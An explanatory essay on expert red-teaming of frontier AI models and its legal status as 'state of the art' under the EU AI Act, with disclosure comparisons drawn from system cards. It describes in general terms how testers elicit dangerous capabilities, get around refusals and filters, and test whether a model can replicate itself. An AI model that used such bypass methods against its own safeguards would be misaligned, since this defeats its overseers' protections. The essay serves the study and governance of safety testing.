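# Expert red-teaming of frontier AI models: whether it is "state of the art" in law without a common protocol

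## What an expert red team does

Expert red-teaming is the adversarial testing of an AI model by people with professional knowledge of a hazard, such as biologists and chemists for weapons or security researchers for hacking. They mostly test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Developers cannot list in advance everything users might get such a model to do, so before release, and sometimes after, they ask specialists to try to make it produce something dangerous. The developer then reports part of what happened in a system card, a document published at release that describes the model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023), for an image generator, covers external expert red-teaming, evaluations of the main risks, and the company's measures against them, as system cards usually do.

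According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the term "red team" comes from American war games that pitted "blue" teams against enemy "red" ones, and computer security later borrowed it for people who attack a system to test it. The results of a computer security test are fairly easy to interpret, because the testers either got in or did not. The results of testing a language model are often harder to interpret, which is why developers need specialists.

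A layperson can see whether a model refused to give laboratory instructions, but only someone who has done such work can tell whether the instructions are correct and whether they would help an attacker more than an hour with a search engine. OpenAI met this problem with GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. The company wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that wrong answers on weapons topics often looked persuasive and that longer answers were more likely to contain errors. The security experts it hired found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws but did poorly at building working attacks from them, a weakness that a layperson could easily have missed because the explanations were fluent.

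Specialists are still needed even though models have improved. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace rare expert talent. One reason, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, was that the model still made too many hard-to-catch mistakes, which a non-specialist would miss.

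### From a threat to a repeatable test

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes in some detail how the company plans an exercise, meaning one round of red-teaming with a given team, model version, set of instructions and amount of time. Nearly every step involves a choice that someone else could reasonably have made differently.

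Staff begin an exercise by writing down what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who would be behind it, and then choose which areas to test first. At OpenAI, employees usually make this choice because they have seen the early test results, and outside experts can then widen or refine it. The choice affects what the team is able to find. In a separate guide to red-teaming tools, CSET gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope, and the team will learn very little about the employees. If the bank fears that someone could persuade an employee to open the vault, it gives the team personnel files.

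Next the developer recruits testers, who can be individuals, academic groups or firms that sell red-teaming, and decides which fields to cover. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own; for DALL·E 3, it focused more on misinformation and bias. OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-4 testers tended to have higher degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

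The choice of model version probably affects what the team can find more than any other choice. Testing an early model without safeguards (measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as refusal training or a filter) lets the team see the model's underlying ability, but the model can be awkward to use and the results may be out of date by release. Testing a nearly finished model with safeguards lets the team look for remaining gaps in them. The released product is the most realistic version to test, but by then the public already has access to it.

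The testing of GPT-4 shows how a red team can fail to establish what a model can do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself to other machines and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at both. But ARC had only early versions, which it could not train further for the task. OpenAI acknowledged that the final model released to the public was better in some respects relevant to this ability. It wrote that ARC would need to test that version, with training of its own, before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. ARC's elicitation, the testers' term for drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, training or computing time, was far from complete.

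The team also needs instructions, which may cover the model's known abilities and limits, existing safeguards, testing priorities and the reporting format. The developer can let experts explore freely, which suits a search for unforeseen risks, or assign them particular domains and threats, which makes results easier to compare. The developer also chooses the interface: direct programming access lets testers send many queries quickly, while the consumer product is closer to what a real user would encounter.

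The experts then question the model, using each answer to decide what to ask next. The developer also decides how much help they get. One GPT-4 tester connected the model to chemistry databases and search tools and tested the combination. When Anthropic worked with biosecurity experts in 2023, its staff taught them how to get around the model's refusals and gave them an interface without the monitoring that covers ordinary users. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* reports, in case studies from the Forum's member companies, that this exercise took more than 150 hours over six months. The choice of when to stop also matters, because a team that stops early may miss a problem it would have found later.

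For each finding, the testers usually record the prompts, the model's responses, the category of risk, a severity rating and how they arrived at that rating. A fixed format makes findings easier to reuse, though the format may not fit a long conversation or a model that operates other software.

Testers need a baseline to judge how severe an alarming answer is. Some of the GPT-4 testers put the same questions to the model and to ordinary search engines, and found that the model sometimes saved several hours of research with no loss of accuracy. The tester's rating is not final, because OpenAI's staff decide whether an example breaks an existing policy or requires a new one. Ahmad and colleagues concede that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. They also write that red-teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company. Without them, the developer assesses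 its own model at the step where independence matters most.

Finally, the developer acts on the findings. It can fix the specific fault, as OpenAI did when testers of its DALL·E systems found a class of prompts that got past the filter against sexual images. It can also build a test to run on every later model. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts like the red-teamers' and had an automatic classifier check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request. Repeatable tests get more out of expensive human work, but they do not replace the next exercise, because the findings are about the version the experts tested and the developer will keep changing the model.

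### What the model can do, and whether the safeguards hold

A red-teaming exercise may test what a model can do when nothing restricts it, or whether safeguards stop people from getting at that ability. People in the field often use "red-teaming" for both. After holding a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, CSET wrote that the line between red-teaming and capability elicitation is particularly unclear. The distinction matters because the same team can give opposite answers to the two questions.

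Suppose a bakery runs a chat model for its customers and wants to make sure the model never helps anyone copy its famous walnut cake. It hires four pastry chefs to try to get the recipe from the model. In the first week, they work with a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, and have a full recipe by Wednesday. They bake it and the cake comes out right, which shows that the model can help someone copy the cake. In the second week, the same chefs test the version the bakery means to release. They try for forty hours and the model politely refuses every time, so the safeguards held, at least against these four people in that week.

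Both results are true of the same underlying model. If the bakery had skipped the first week, it could not have learned from the refusals in the second whether there was a recipe to protect. A hole in the filter would hardly have mattered if the cake had collapsed in the first week.

Microsoft followed roughly this sequence with GPT-4. From October 2022, more than 20 of its in-house specialists explored the model itself, without added protections from Microsoft, to find as many kinds of failure as they could. Later, more than 50 tested Bing Chat, the product built on it, with protections in place. They started with a list of risks from the first round and still found new ones.

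Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 sends certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic reported in its system card that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, while Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 because its filters caught the requests. A reader who saw only Fable 5's scores would badly underestimate what a user could do by breaking the filters. Internal and external red-teamers also attacked those filters.

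Either kind of test can produce a false negative by missing a dangerous ability or weakness that exists. Although an expert who finds a flaw has proved that it exists, a test that finds nothing shows only that this team found nothing with the access and time it had. CSET suggests that tests of safeguards should perhaps always include a version of the model without them for comparison, which would at least show whether the refusals were hiding a dangerous ability.

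Three other methods often appear in the same system cards. A fixed benchmark asks a model a set list of questions and scores the answers, so it is easy to repeat but cannot follow up an odd reply. Automated attacks use AI to generate many attempts, though OpenAI wrote in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that such methods had typically repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. A controlled trial gives the same task to people with and without the model and measures the difference, whereas a red team relies on an expert's judgement of how much the model would help.

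### From DALL·E 2 to public commitments

OpenAI dates its external red-teaming from DALL·E 2, an image generator. In February 2022, before the release, it invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws. One of their main suggestions was to open the system only to trusted users at first. OpenAI took the advice, so the red-teaming changed a release decision. About 400 people had access when Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) appeared.

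The GPT-4 exercise was much larger. OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022, the month it finished training the model, and chose experts in fields ranging from chemistry, nuclear risks and cybersecurity to law, education and healthcare. They tested early versions of the model and then versions with partly developed safeguards, and OpenAI used their findings to direct further testing and fixes. OpenAI described the exercise as very useful but not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks. The size of the team is a little uncertain, because the *GPT-4 Technical Report* refers to more than 50 experts, whereas the Frontier Model Forum gives 41 recruits.

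Governments took up the idea quickly. In July 2023, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), several companies voluntarily committed to internal and external red-teaming, drawing on independent domain experts, for every major public release of a model more powerful than existing ones. They also promised to publish the results of adversarial testing and to work on shared standards. The document describes safety evaluation, including red-teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry". In May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East made further commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists red-teaming for severe and novel threats among "current best practices". Reid Hoffman, co-founder of one of the signatories, went further in the UK government's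 *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), applauding the commitments for spreading "the state of the art in frontier AI safety".

Neither set of commitments specifies how many experts a company must engage, for how many hours, or which version of the model they must have access to. Seven months after Seoul, participants in the CSET workshop acknowledged that there were no best practices for red-teaming. Anthropic, in its account of the 2023 biosecurity exercise, called the process "more art than science" and wanted a repeatable one so that people could compare models against a shared baseline.

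Red-teaming still has no common protocol. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Some required no expertise, while others called for licensed professionals, and time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. This range overstates the differences among expert exercises, because only 38 of the 228 relied on human testers, and not all of those were specialists. Still, the paper concludes that two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same class of harm may have almost nothing in common in their instructions.

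The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most risk management remains voluntary, but a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into legal requirements. The EU's AI Act requires testing that reflects the "state of the art". Almost every leading developer has promised to carry out expert red-teaming, but regulators applying that standard have no agreed procedure for checking whether a developer has done it properly.

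## What "state of the art" means in safety law

The term "state of the art" is older than language models, and its meaning depends on the area of law. The legal scholar Sandra Schmitz explains in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’* that patent law uses it to judge whether an invention is new. In product liability law it can be a defence, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge that existed when the product went on sale. In safety law it sets the level of a company's duty. The company has to take account of the best protection that current technology offers, so the duty becomes more demanding as technology improves.

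Legislators rarely define "state of the art". Schmitz looked at EU laws on data protection, network security, telecommunications, medical devices, radio equipment and machinery and found no standard definition in any of them. The omission is deliberate, because a law that named a particular technique would soon be out of date. But a company still needs to know what to do, and somebody has to decide whether it did enough. One method for deciding comes from a German dispute over a nuclear reactor.

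### The three steps of the Kalkar decision

In December 1972 German authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a plant only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. An administrative court believed that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for something so dangerous. The question went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the law in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) and described three ways in which a legislature can tie a safety duty to technical progress.

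The law can refer to generally accepted rules of technology. Officials and judges then only have to find out what most practitioners think, which is fairly easy, but the standard lags behind new developments. If the law refers instead to the state of the art, the standard does not depend on general recognition or practical confirmation. It keeps up better with new developments, but the facts are harder for courts and agencies to establish. The law can also go further, as the Atomic Energy Act did, and refer to the state of science and technology. According to Schmitz, this means the latest scientific knowledge, whether or not anyone can yet put it into practice.

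Suppose a hotel has a legal duty to protect its guests from burglars. The "generally accepted rules" standard allows it to fit the lock that most locksmiths would fit. The "state of the art" standard requires it to look for the most effective lock it can buy, even if most locksmiths have never handled one. The "state of science and technology" standard requires it to also take into account a lock that exists only in a university laboratory.

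| Step | Adoption | Proof | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Most practitioners accept the method | It has stood the test of practice | It is in ordinary use, though better methods may exist |
| State of the art | General acceptance is unnecessary | It must look suitable for practice; a long record is unnecessary | It is available on the market |
| State of science and technology | Acceptance in practice is unnecessary | The latest scientific findings are enough | Present feasibility is unnecessary |

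German sources differ on how much proof the middle step requires. The Constitutional Court wrote that practical confirmation was unnecessary. The German law on industrial emissions, which Schmitz quotes, requires signs that a technique is suitable in practice and gives special weight to comparable techniques that have already worked. The difference matters for expert red-teaming because developers adopted it without an agreed way of checking it.

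The judges also explained why they accepted open wording in a law about plutonium. Rigid rules, they wrote, would be "regression at the expense of safety", because they would block improvements in protection as well as reductions. The law did not require absolute certainty that no damage would occur, but the greater the possible harm, the less likely an accident had to be. The judges left the executive to keep assessing risks and adjusting precautions, because they thought it better equipped to do so than parliament.

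Schmitz argues that the three steps also work in EU law because they do not depend on any particular technology. The argument is reasonable, but it is a scholar's view, and a German constitutional ruling does not bind EU judges. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Until the Court does so, the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own reading.

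### How IT security experts score a measure

IT security practitioners have had to apply the scale to actual products. Germany's IT Security Act of 2015 required operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to keep their security at the state of the art, but did not specify what that was. TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, set up a task force to work it out. Its *State of the art* page presents the resulting guideline as a starting point for companies and their suppliers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, cooperated on the English version and announced it in *What is "state of the art" in IT security?*

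In the 2023 edition, Bartels, Barth and colleagues take the three steps directly from Kalkar. They define the state of the art as the best-performing security measure on the market for achieving the law's objective. A new measure begins in research and becomes state of the art when it goes on sale. As more companies adopt it and standards bodies describe it, it moves towards the generally accepted rules. If experts lose confidence in it, for instance because attackers have broken it, companies should stop using it.

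To place a measure on the scale, assessors answer a set of questions about how far specialists recognise it and how far it has proved itself in practice. Each question has three possible answers, and assessors must justify their choice. The average scores determine the measure's position on a chart. Other security experts then review the entry anonymously, and a panel discusses their assessments and can reject the entry. TeleTrusT aims to publish a new edition every two years. Bartels and colleagues also expect companies to compare their own measures regularly with the alternatives on the market, not just install updates after a single assessment.

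The guideline has no legal force, but people treat it as if it had some. According to Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), a law firm's note on the June 2025 update, the guideline often features in audits, procurement and supervisory assessments. Voluntary guidance can evidently give an undefined legal phrase a fairly definite working meaning, provided somebody keeps the guidance current and explains how they reached each judgement.

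The method is less clearly suited to red-teaming. Market entry is a sensible threshold for a firewall, but expert red-teaming is a procedure, and although firms sell it, it would be hard to say when it entered the market. Bartels and colleagues concede that the state of the art is hard to distinguish from generally accepted rules, especially for organisational measures, which are often judged against a written standard that people elsewhere call "best practice". Their questions about expert recognition and proof in practice would apply to red-teaming more easily than their market test would.

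The definition of "state of the art" does not include cost. Schmitz describes the state of the art as an objective criterion, so a company's lack of money or staff does not change it. Cost still matters because laws usually combine the phrase with words such as "appropriate" or "proportionate", which may excuse a company from using the most advanced measure. EU environmental law, by contrast, requires the "best available techniques" and includes economic viability for the industry in the definition of that term.

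### What Article 55 requires

The AI Act's rules on adversarial testing cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55(1)(a) has required providers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of that evaluation, they must carry out adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks, and must document it (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change the wording of this paragraph (consolidated text in Eduverse, *General-purpose AI models*).

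Grammatically, "state of the art" describes the protocols and tools, and the paragraph does not mention specialists such as biologists or hackers. "Adversarial testing" is also broader than expert red-teaming, since a company's own engineers or a program that generates attacks could do it. Specialists are therefore necessary only if a protocol without them could not reflect the state of the art.

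The word "standardised" is harder to interpret. On the more natural reading, adversarial testing must itself follow a standardised protocol, because providers must evaluate models according to such protocols and that evaluation includes adversarial testing. This reading also gives the word a purpose, since the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, would have trouble comparing results across models if every provider could test in its own way.

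But expert red-teaming has no common protocol. If the duty depends on one, either every provider has been in breach since August 2025 or the duty has no effect until somebody writes the protocol. Legislators probably wanted neither. They knew that formal standards would come late, because the second paragraph of the same article lets providers rely on a code of practice until the publication of a harmonised standard, which is an official European standard written at the Commission's request. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, by the policy think tank interface, explains that European standards bodies can take years to write detailed technical standards, far too long for rules that were about to apply. The EU developed the code to fill the gap.

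On the other reading, a provider must do adversarial testing whether or not a standardised protocol exists. The paragraph uses separate verbs for the testing, "conducting and documenting", and states a separate purpose for it, and a provider can conduct and document tests without a shared procedure. But "standardised" then has very little effect on the testing requirement. A company could have two employees try some offensive questions for an afternoon, write up the results carefully, and argue that it had conducted and documented adversarial testing.

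Article 55 uses "harmonised standard" for the official kind, so "standardised protocols" presumably means something wider. It might include a procedure that several developers share, or perhaps even one that a single company has written down and follows every time. The last possibility stretches the word, since standardising something normally means making it match what others do. Still, the better reading is probably that providers must do the testing now and that "standardised" bears on how they must do it. A provider whose procedure resembles nobody else's, or changes with each model, would find it harder to show that it complied.

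Even then, the requirement to be standardised can conflict with the requirement to be state of the art. Bartels and colleagues say standardisation is part of what moves a measure out of the state of the art and into the generally accepted rules. Schmitz notes that German law presumes, unless someone proves otherwise, that official technical standards express those rules. A new way of testing models may be the best available, but it will not have a standardised protocol yet. The two requirements are compatible only if somebody revises the protocol often enough for it to keep up, which is what TeleTrusT tries to do with its two-year cycle.

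The European Commission's *Recital 114* describes evaluations, in particular before a model first goes on the market, including adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals are explanatory passages at the start of an EU law that help lawyers interpret its articles but create no duties themselves. Under this wording, an in-house team can be enough in some cases, but the recital does not explain when outside testers are appropriate. It also does not mention a standardised protocol, which slightly favours the view that the testing is required even without one.

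None of this is certain. In April 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* introduced the first scholarly commentary devoted to this part of the Act. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said many of the most consequential provisions on frontier AI allow more than one reasonable interpretation.

### The Code of Practice: beyond best practice

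The EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary route to compliance that Article 55 anticipates, does define the phrase. Independent experts led the drafting of its chapter on safety and security. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as what providers of these models accept at the time as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It also allows for "more innovative" methods that go beyond the state of the art.

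This is much like the German scale, with best practice in the place of generally accepted rules and the state of the art again in the middle, but there are two differences. The Code counts research as part of the forefront, while German lawyers would put a method that nobody has yet used outside a laboratory at the top level. The group whose acceptance makes something best practice is also much smaller. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, whereas the German rules depend on majority opinion across the whole engineering profession.

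The Seoul commitments counted red-teaming among "current best practices", while Reid Hoffman, in praising it, spoke of the state of the art. The two phrases mean much the same in ordinary English, but under the Code's definition "state of the art" is a higher standard than best practice. A developer does not meet it by showing only that its competitors do the same thing.

The Code requires signatories to conduct "at least state-of-the-art" model evaluations. It names red-teaming as one example of a method, alongside question sets, benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people with a task, so it does not explicitly require expert red-teaming. It does require open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and tests of whether people can get around safeguards, and specialists are an obvious choice for both. It also has rules on evaluators' qualifications and time.

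Evaluations must also be reproducible, meaning that other researchers could get consistent results under the same conditions. A provider can demonstrate this by having independent third parties repeat the test, or by securely giving the AI Office enough data, code and documentation. This requirement is difficult to meet with expert red-teaming, which depends on the expert's judgement about what to ask next. A provider can record the instructions, the model version, the tools and every conversation, but not everything that made a virologist suspicious of an answer.

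Under the Code's first recital, providers will often need state-of-the-art methods, but they may use a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" exclude a systemic risk. Suppose the concern is that a model could help someone write malware, and the model cannot produce a working ten-line program even after engineers have spent weeks training it to. The provider does not need a team of hackers to test it as well. A mere refusal to write the program would not be enough to exclude the risk.

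The scope of the Code's exception depends a good deal on how "conclusively" is interpreted. The judges in Kalkar accepted that nobody could exclude future nuclear damage with absolute certainty. If the exception required such certainty, no provider could ever use it. A more workable interpretation is that the simple test must leave no serious doubt, which will be easier to show for a weak model than for one close to the frontier. Most of the models in question are close to the frontier, so the exception will probably matter in only a few cases.

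Providers may also replace a method with a better one. Under the Code's sixth recital, an alternative that is at least as safe and more efficient advances the state of the art and merits consideration for wider adoption. An automated system that found everything the experts found, at a tenth of the price, could in principle replace them. The provider must keep a justification for the methods it relies on and give it to the AI Office on request. The Code does not explain how the AI Office should choose between two providers that persuasively justify different methods.

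### Who decides where the forefront is

One answer is that providers set the state of the art through their own practice. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes a European Commission definition that gives this view some support. The definition, which the Commission gave to the European standards bodies when it asked them to write standards for AI, describes a developed stage of technical capability that is "accepted as good practice in technology" and need not include research still at an experimental stage. The approach is also practical, because regulators can ask companies what they do, a company can learn what is required of it by looking at its peers, and providers know their own models better than anyone else does.

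The Commission's definition is weaker support than it first appears. It predates the Code, whose definition explicitly goes "beyond best practice", and it leaves open whose acceptance is required. It also refers to the consolidated findings of science, which are not for a handful of companies to settle among themselves.

A more serious problem is that the companies would set the standard by which they are judged. If none of the 5 to 15 providers gave outside experts a helpful-only model, withholding it would be normal practice and no provider would fall short of the standard. Schmitz makes a similar point about IT security, where industry associations can propose standards for their own sector and have an interest in getting official approval for what they already consider best practice. Germany's federal IT security office approved the first such standard, for the water industry, in 2017.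 Bartels and colleagues say it remains unclear how its requirements were chosen or which criteria the office used to approve them.

The other answer is that a wider community of experts decides. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society. They note that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which measures qualify or how to settle competing claims. They argue that if best practice is what providers accept, anything beyond it needs validation from a broader group, including academics, civil society and independent experts. In their view, anyone can advance the state of the art if the claim passes a check such as peer review or independent reproduction.

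In its summary of the memo, The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) sets out three criteria for judging a measure:

- **Availability.** Providers must be able to adopt the measure now, so an aspiration does not count. Its inventor need not publish every detail if publication would be dangerous or would make the measure less effective.
- **Proportionality.** The measure should offer the best available balance between effectiveness and burden. Where a risk is high or uncertain, precaution can justify a more demanding measure at greater cost.
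- **Verifiability.** People other than the provider must be able to examine the claim that the measure works. That requires clear documentation and, for anything that involves experiments, reproducible results.

Availability is close to the market test in IT security, but it suits procedures better because a procedure can be available without being sold. Proportionality makes burden part of the definition, as EU environmental law does, whereas Schmitz treats cost as a separate question. This difference could matter for expert red-teaming, which takes a lot of scarce experts' time. On Schmitz's account, a large expert team could be the state of the art even if some providers had a good excuse for not hiring one, while on the memo's account the expense could prevent it from being the state of the art at all.

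Verifiability is the hardest of the three for red-teaming to satisfy, because the details an outsider would need to check an exercise may include instructions for causing harm. The memo proposes limiting who can see those details. Suppose a university group discovers that biologists find far more gaps in a model's safeguards when they work with someone skilled at getting around refusals. The group would send its evidence to the AI Office through a secure channel. The AI Office would assess it against the criteria, with help from the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise on these rules, if the claim was contested. If the method met the criteria, the AI Office would announce it as the new state of the art and list it in a public register of current measures, with tighter access to the sensitive details.

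A register would address the risk that a company learns what open legal language requires only after violating it. It would also let people outside the companies see the standard and challenge it. In the meantime, a taskforce of the Code's signatories is supposed to tell providers about the state of the art, but Eder and colleagues want something that informs everyone else too.

The memo's legal argument has a gap, however. The Code places the state of the art beyond what providers collectively accept, but this does not mean that outsiders must validate it. One provider could be ahead of all the others, with a method that no outside expert has heard of yet. The memo's requirement of independent checking is a sensible safeguard against a company that claims to be ahead without evidence. But the Code's definition does not include that requirement, and a provider could fairly object to an enforcement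 decision that treated it as part of the text.

Experts also disagree, even about basic questions when a field is young. The Constitutional Court warned in 1978 that a "state of the art" standard makes it harder for agencies and courts to establish the facts, and Schmitz writes that officials applying it may have to enter disputes among technicians. Independent researchers often lack access to unreleased models, so they may endorse a method without having been able to try it on the models where it matters. A provider would have to choose its testers and finish its evaluations before experts had settled their disagreements.

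The memo leaves the final judgment to the AI Office, much as the judges in Kalkar left the assessment of nuclear risk to the executive. That works only if the office can follow the field closely, starting with the memo's first step of watching for gaps in current practice. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter praised the office's staff but warned that they were too few and too busy with urgent deadlines. They wrote that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI development and thinking about what it meant for the office's work.

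## What developers disclose about their expert red teams

Article 55 requires providers to document their adversarial testing, but not to publish the documents. Outsiders learn about expert red-teaming mostly from system cards, which developers write in whatever format they choose. Regulators can ask for more. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the EU's Code of Practice and a Californian law on frontier AI, and refers readers to it for details of how it consults outside experts. A developer may have counted its testers even if its system card omits the number, but anyone who has only that card cannot tell whether the exercise was larger or smaller than a competitor's.

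### Eight exercises from two developers

The table below compares five exercises from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 with three from Amazon's 2025 report on Nova, an older family of models. Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with added safeguards. The table leaves out benchmarks and purely automated attacks.

| Exercise | Number of testers | Background | Time | Model version | Finding on the hazard |
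|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: biology panel | Not stated | Biological defence, virology, biosecurity | Not stated | Mostly an earlier helpful-only version, with web search and research tools | Median score for helpfulness to an expert: 2 out of 4 |
| Anthropic: chemistry panel | 3 | Chemical defence | Not stated | As above | Two likened it to a knowledgeable specialist; one gave it 0 |
| Anthropic: biology planning exercise | 5 biologists, plus language-model experts | PhDs: 2 in plant disease, 3 in general microbiology | 16 hours | As above | Generalists came close to specialists |
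| Anthropic: cyber safeguards, Trajectory Labs | Not stated | Not stated | About 74 hours | Fable 5.1, with safeguards | No working attack from Fable 5.1 alone |
| Anthropic: cyber safeguards, 10a Labs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Fable 5.1, with safeguards | No output that an attacker could use |
| Amazon: biology, Deloitte | Not stated | Consultants in AI and biology | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
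| Amazon: chemistry, Gomes Group | Not stated | University group that applies AI to chemistry | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amazon: radiological and nuclear, Nemesys | 8 | Operational and technical knowledge | 6-hour planning cycle | Not stated | Not stated |

Eighteen of the table's forty cells, excluding the first column, read "not stated". Anthropic gives a model version and a finding for all five exercises, but a working time for only two. Amazon describes what kind of people did the work, but not which model version they tested or how dangerous they found it to be. Amazon's document is the older of the two, so the table doesn't reliably show which company is more open today.

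Only two exercises have both a disclosed number of people and a disclosed duration, the minimum needed to calculate expert-hours. In Anthropic's planning exercise, five biologists worked for 16 hours, a total of 80 expert-hours, not counting the language-model experts who worked with them. In the Nemesys exercise, eight experts in two teams worked on two scenarios over a six-hour planning cycle. That makes 48 expert-hours if the cycle covered both scenarios, or 96 if each scenario had its own cycle.

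Trajectory Labs' 74 hours on Fable 5.1 are harder still to interpret. The firm sent more than 6,500 requests in that time, or about one every 41 seconds. One person could not read and think about each reply at that speed, so either several people worked at once or software sent many of the requests. Anthropic does not say whether the 74 hours are the testers' combined working time or the length of the exercise.

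Anthropic reports its automated tests more precisely than its human ones. For an in-house program that attacks Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, it gives the limit on calls to the model (400), the number of runs per model (eight), the types of task, and every change since it last reported the test. It could presumably report equivalent facts about its biologists. The card does include a chart with a dot for each expert rating, which a reader could use to try to estimate the size of the panel.

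It is also unclear who employs those biologists and chemists. Anthropic mentions internal and external panels in its overview of methods, but describes the red-teaming as internal when it reports the results. The recital to the AI Act allows either kind of tester, but readers need to know which kind produced the ratings to judge how independent they are.

Anthropic ran a larger planning exercise for Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results for two scenarios with 16 participants each, again over 16 hours. A team of specialists in viruses that infect bacteria wrote the highest-rated report, but no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The expert panel for Mythos 5.1 had used a different scale, from 0 to 3, on which a 3 means that a motivated expert could carry out the plan without significant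 changes. Feasibility scores from the two exercises therefore can't be compared directly, because a 3 is the top score for Mythos 5.1 but a low one for Mythos 5.2.

### Who counts as an expert

In biology, developers usually define an expert by qualifications and field, but the definition varies with the task. The task in the planning exercise for Mythos 5.1 was to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The three microbiologists who took part all had PhDs and would count as experts in most system cards, but here they were the "generalists" because the other two biologists specialised in plant disease. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists did notice a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged,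 but five teams are too few to settle how much specialists matter.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic identifies its outside testers only by the names of their firms. Credentials matter somewhat less here than in weapons testing, because a computer can often check whether an attack worked, while nobody can safely test a weapons plan by carrying it out. But the results still need interpretation. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks in Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was ordinary defensive work and that the other ten used only requests its policy allows. Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic therefore summarized the 11 reports as showing no working attack by Fable 5.1 alone. That summary seems fair, and Anthropic published enough for readers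 to see how it reached that conclusion.

Nuclear and radiological testing requires a different kind of knowledge. According to Amazon, Nemesys used eight people with "operational and technological knowledge", who built and refined plans for how a group outside government might acquire illicit material. Someone who understands smuggling or security at a nuclear site might be more useful for this than a physicist. Amazon's description covers both kinds of expert, but Amazon does not say how many of each Nemesys used.

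Some of the largest groups of experts mentioned in system cards were not red-teaming the models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers to 36 virology experts, 19 PhD scientists with laboratory experience, another 12 PhD experts, and 14 outside experts. The first three groups answered test questions so that OpenAI could compare their scores with the model's. The 14 outside experts answered a survey that helped OpenAI choose thresholds for its newest tests. This work is useful, and it gives OpenAI numerical thresholds, which red teams often lack. On the virology questions, for instance, the experts averaged 22.1 percent, OpenAI set its threshold at 31 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78 percent. But none of these experts were trying to make the model do something dangerous, so counting them as red-teamers would be a mistake.

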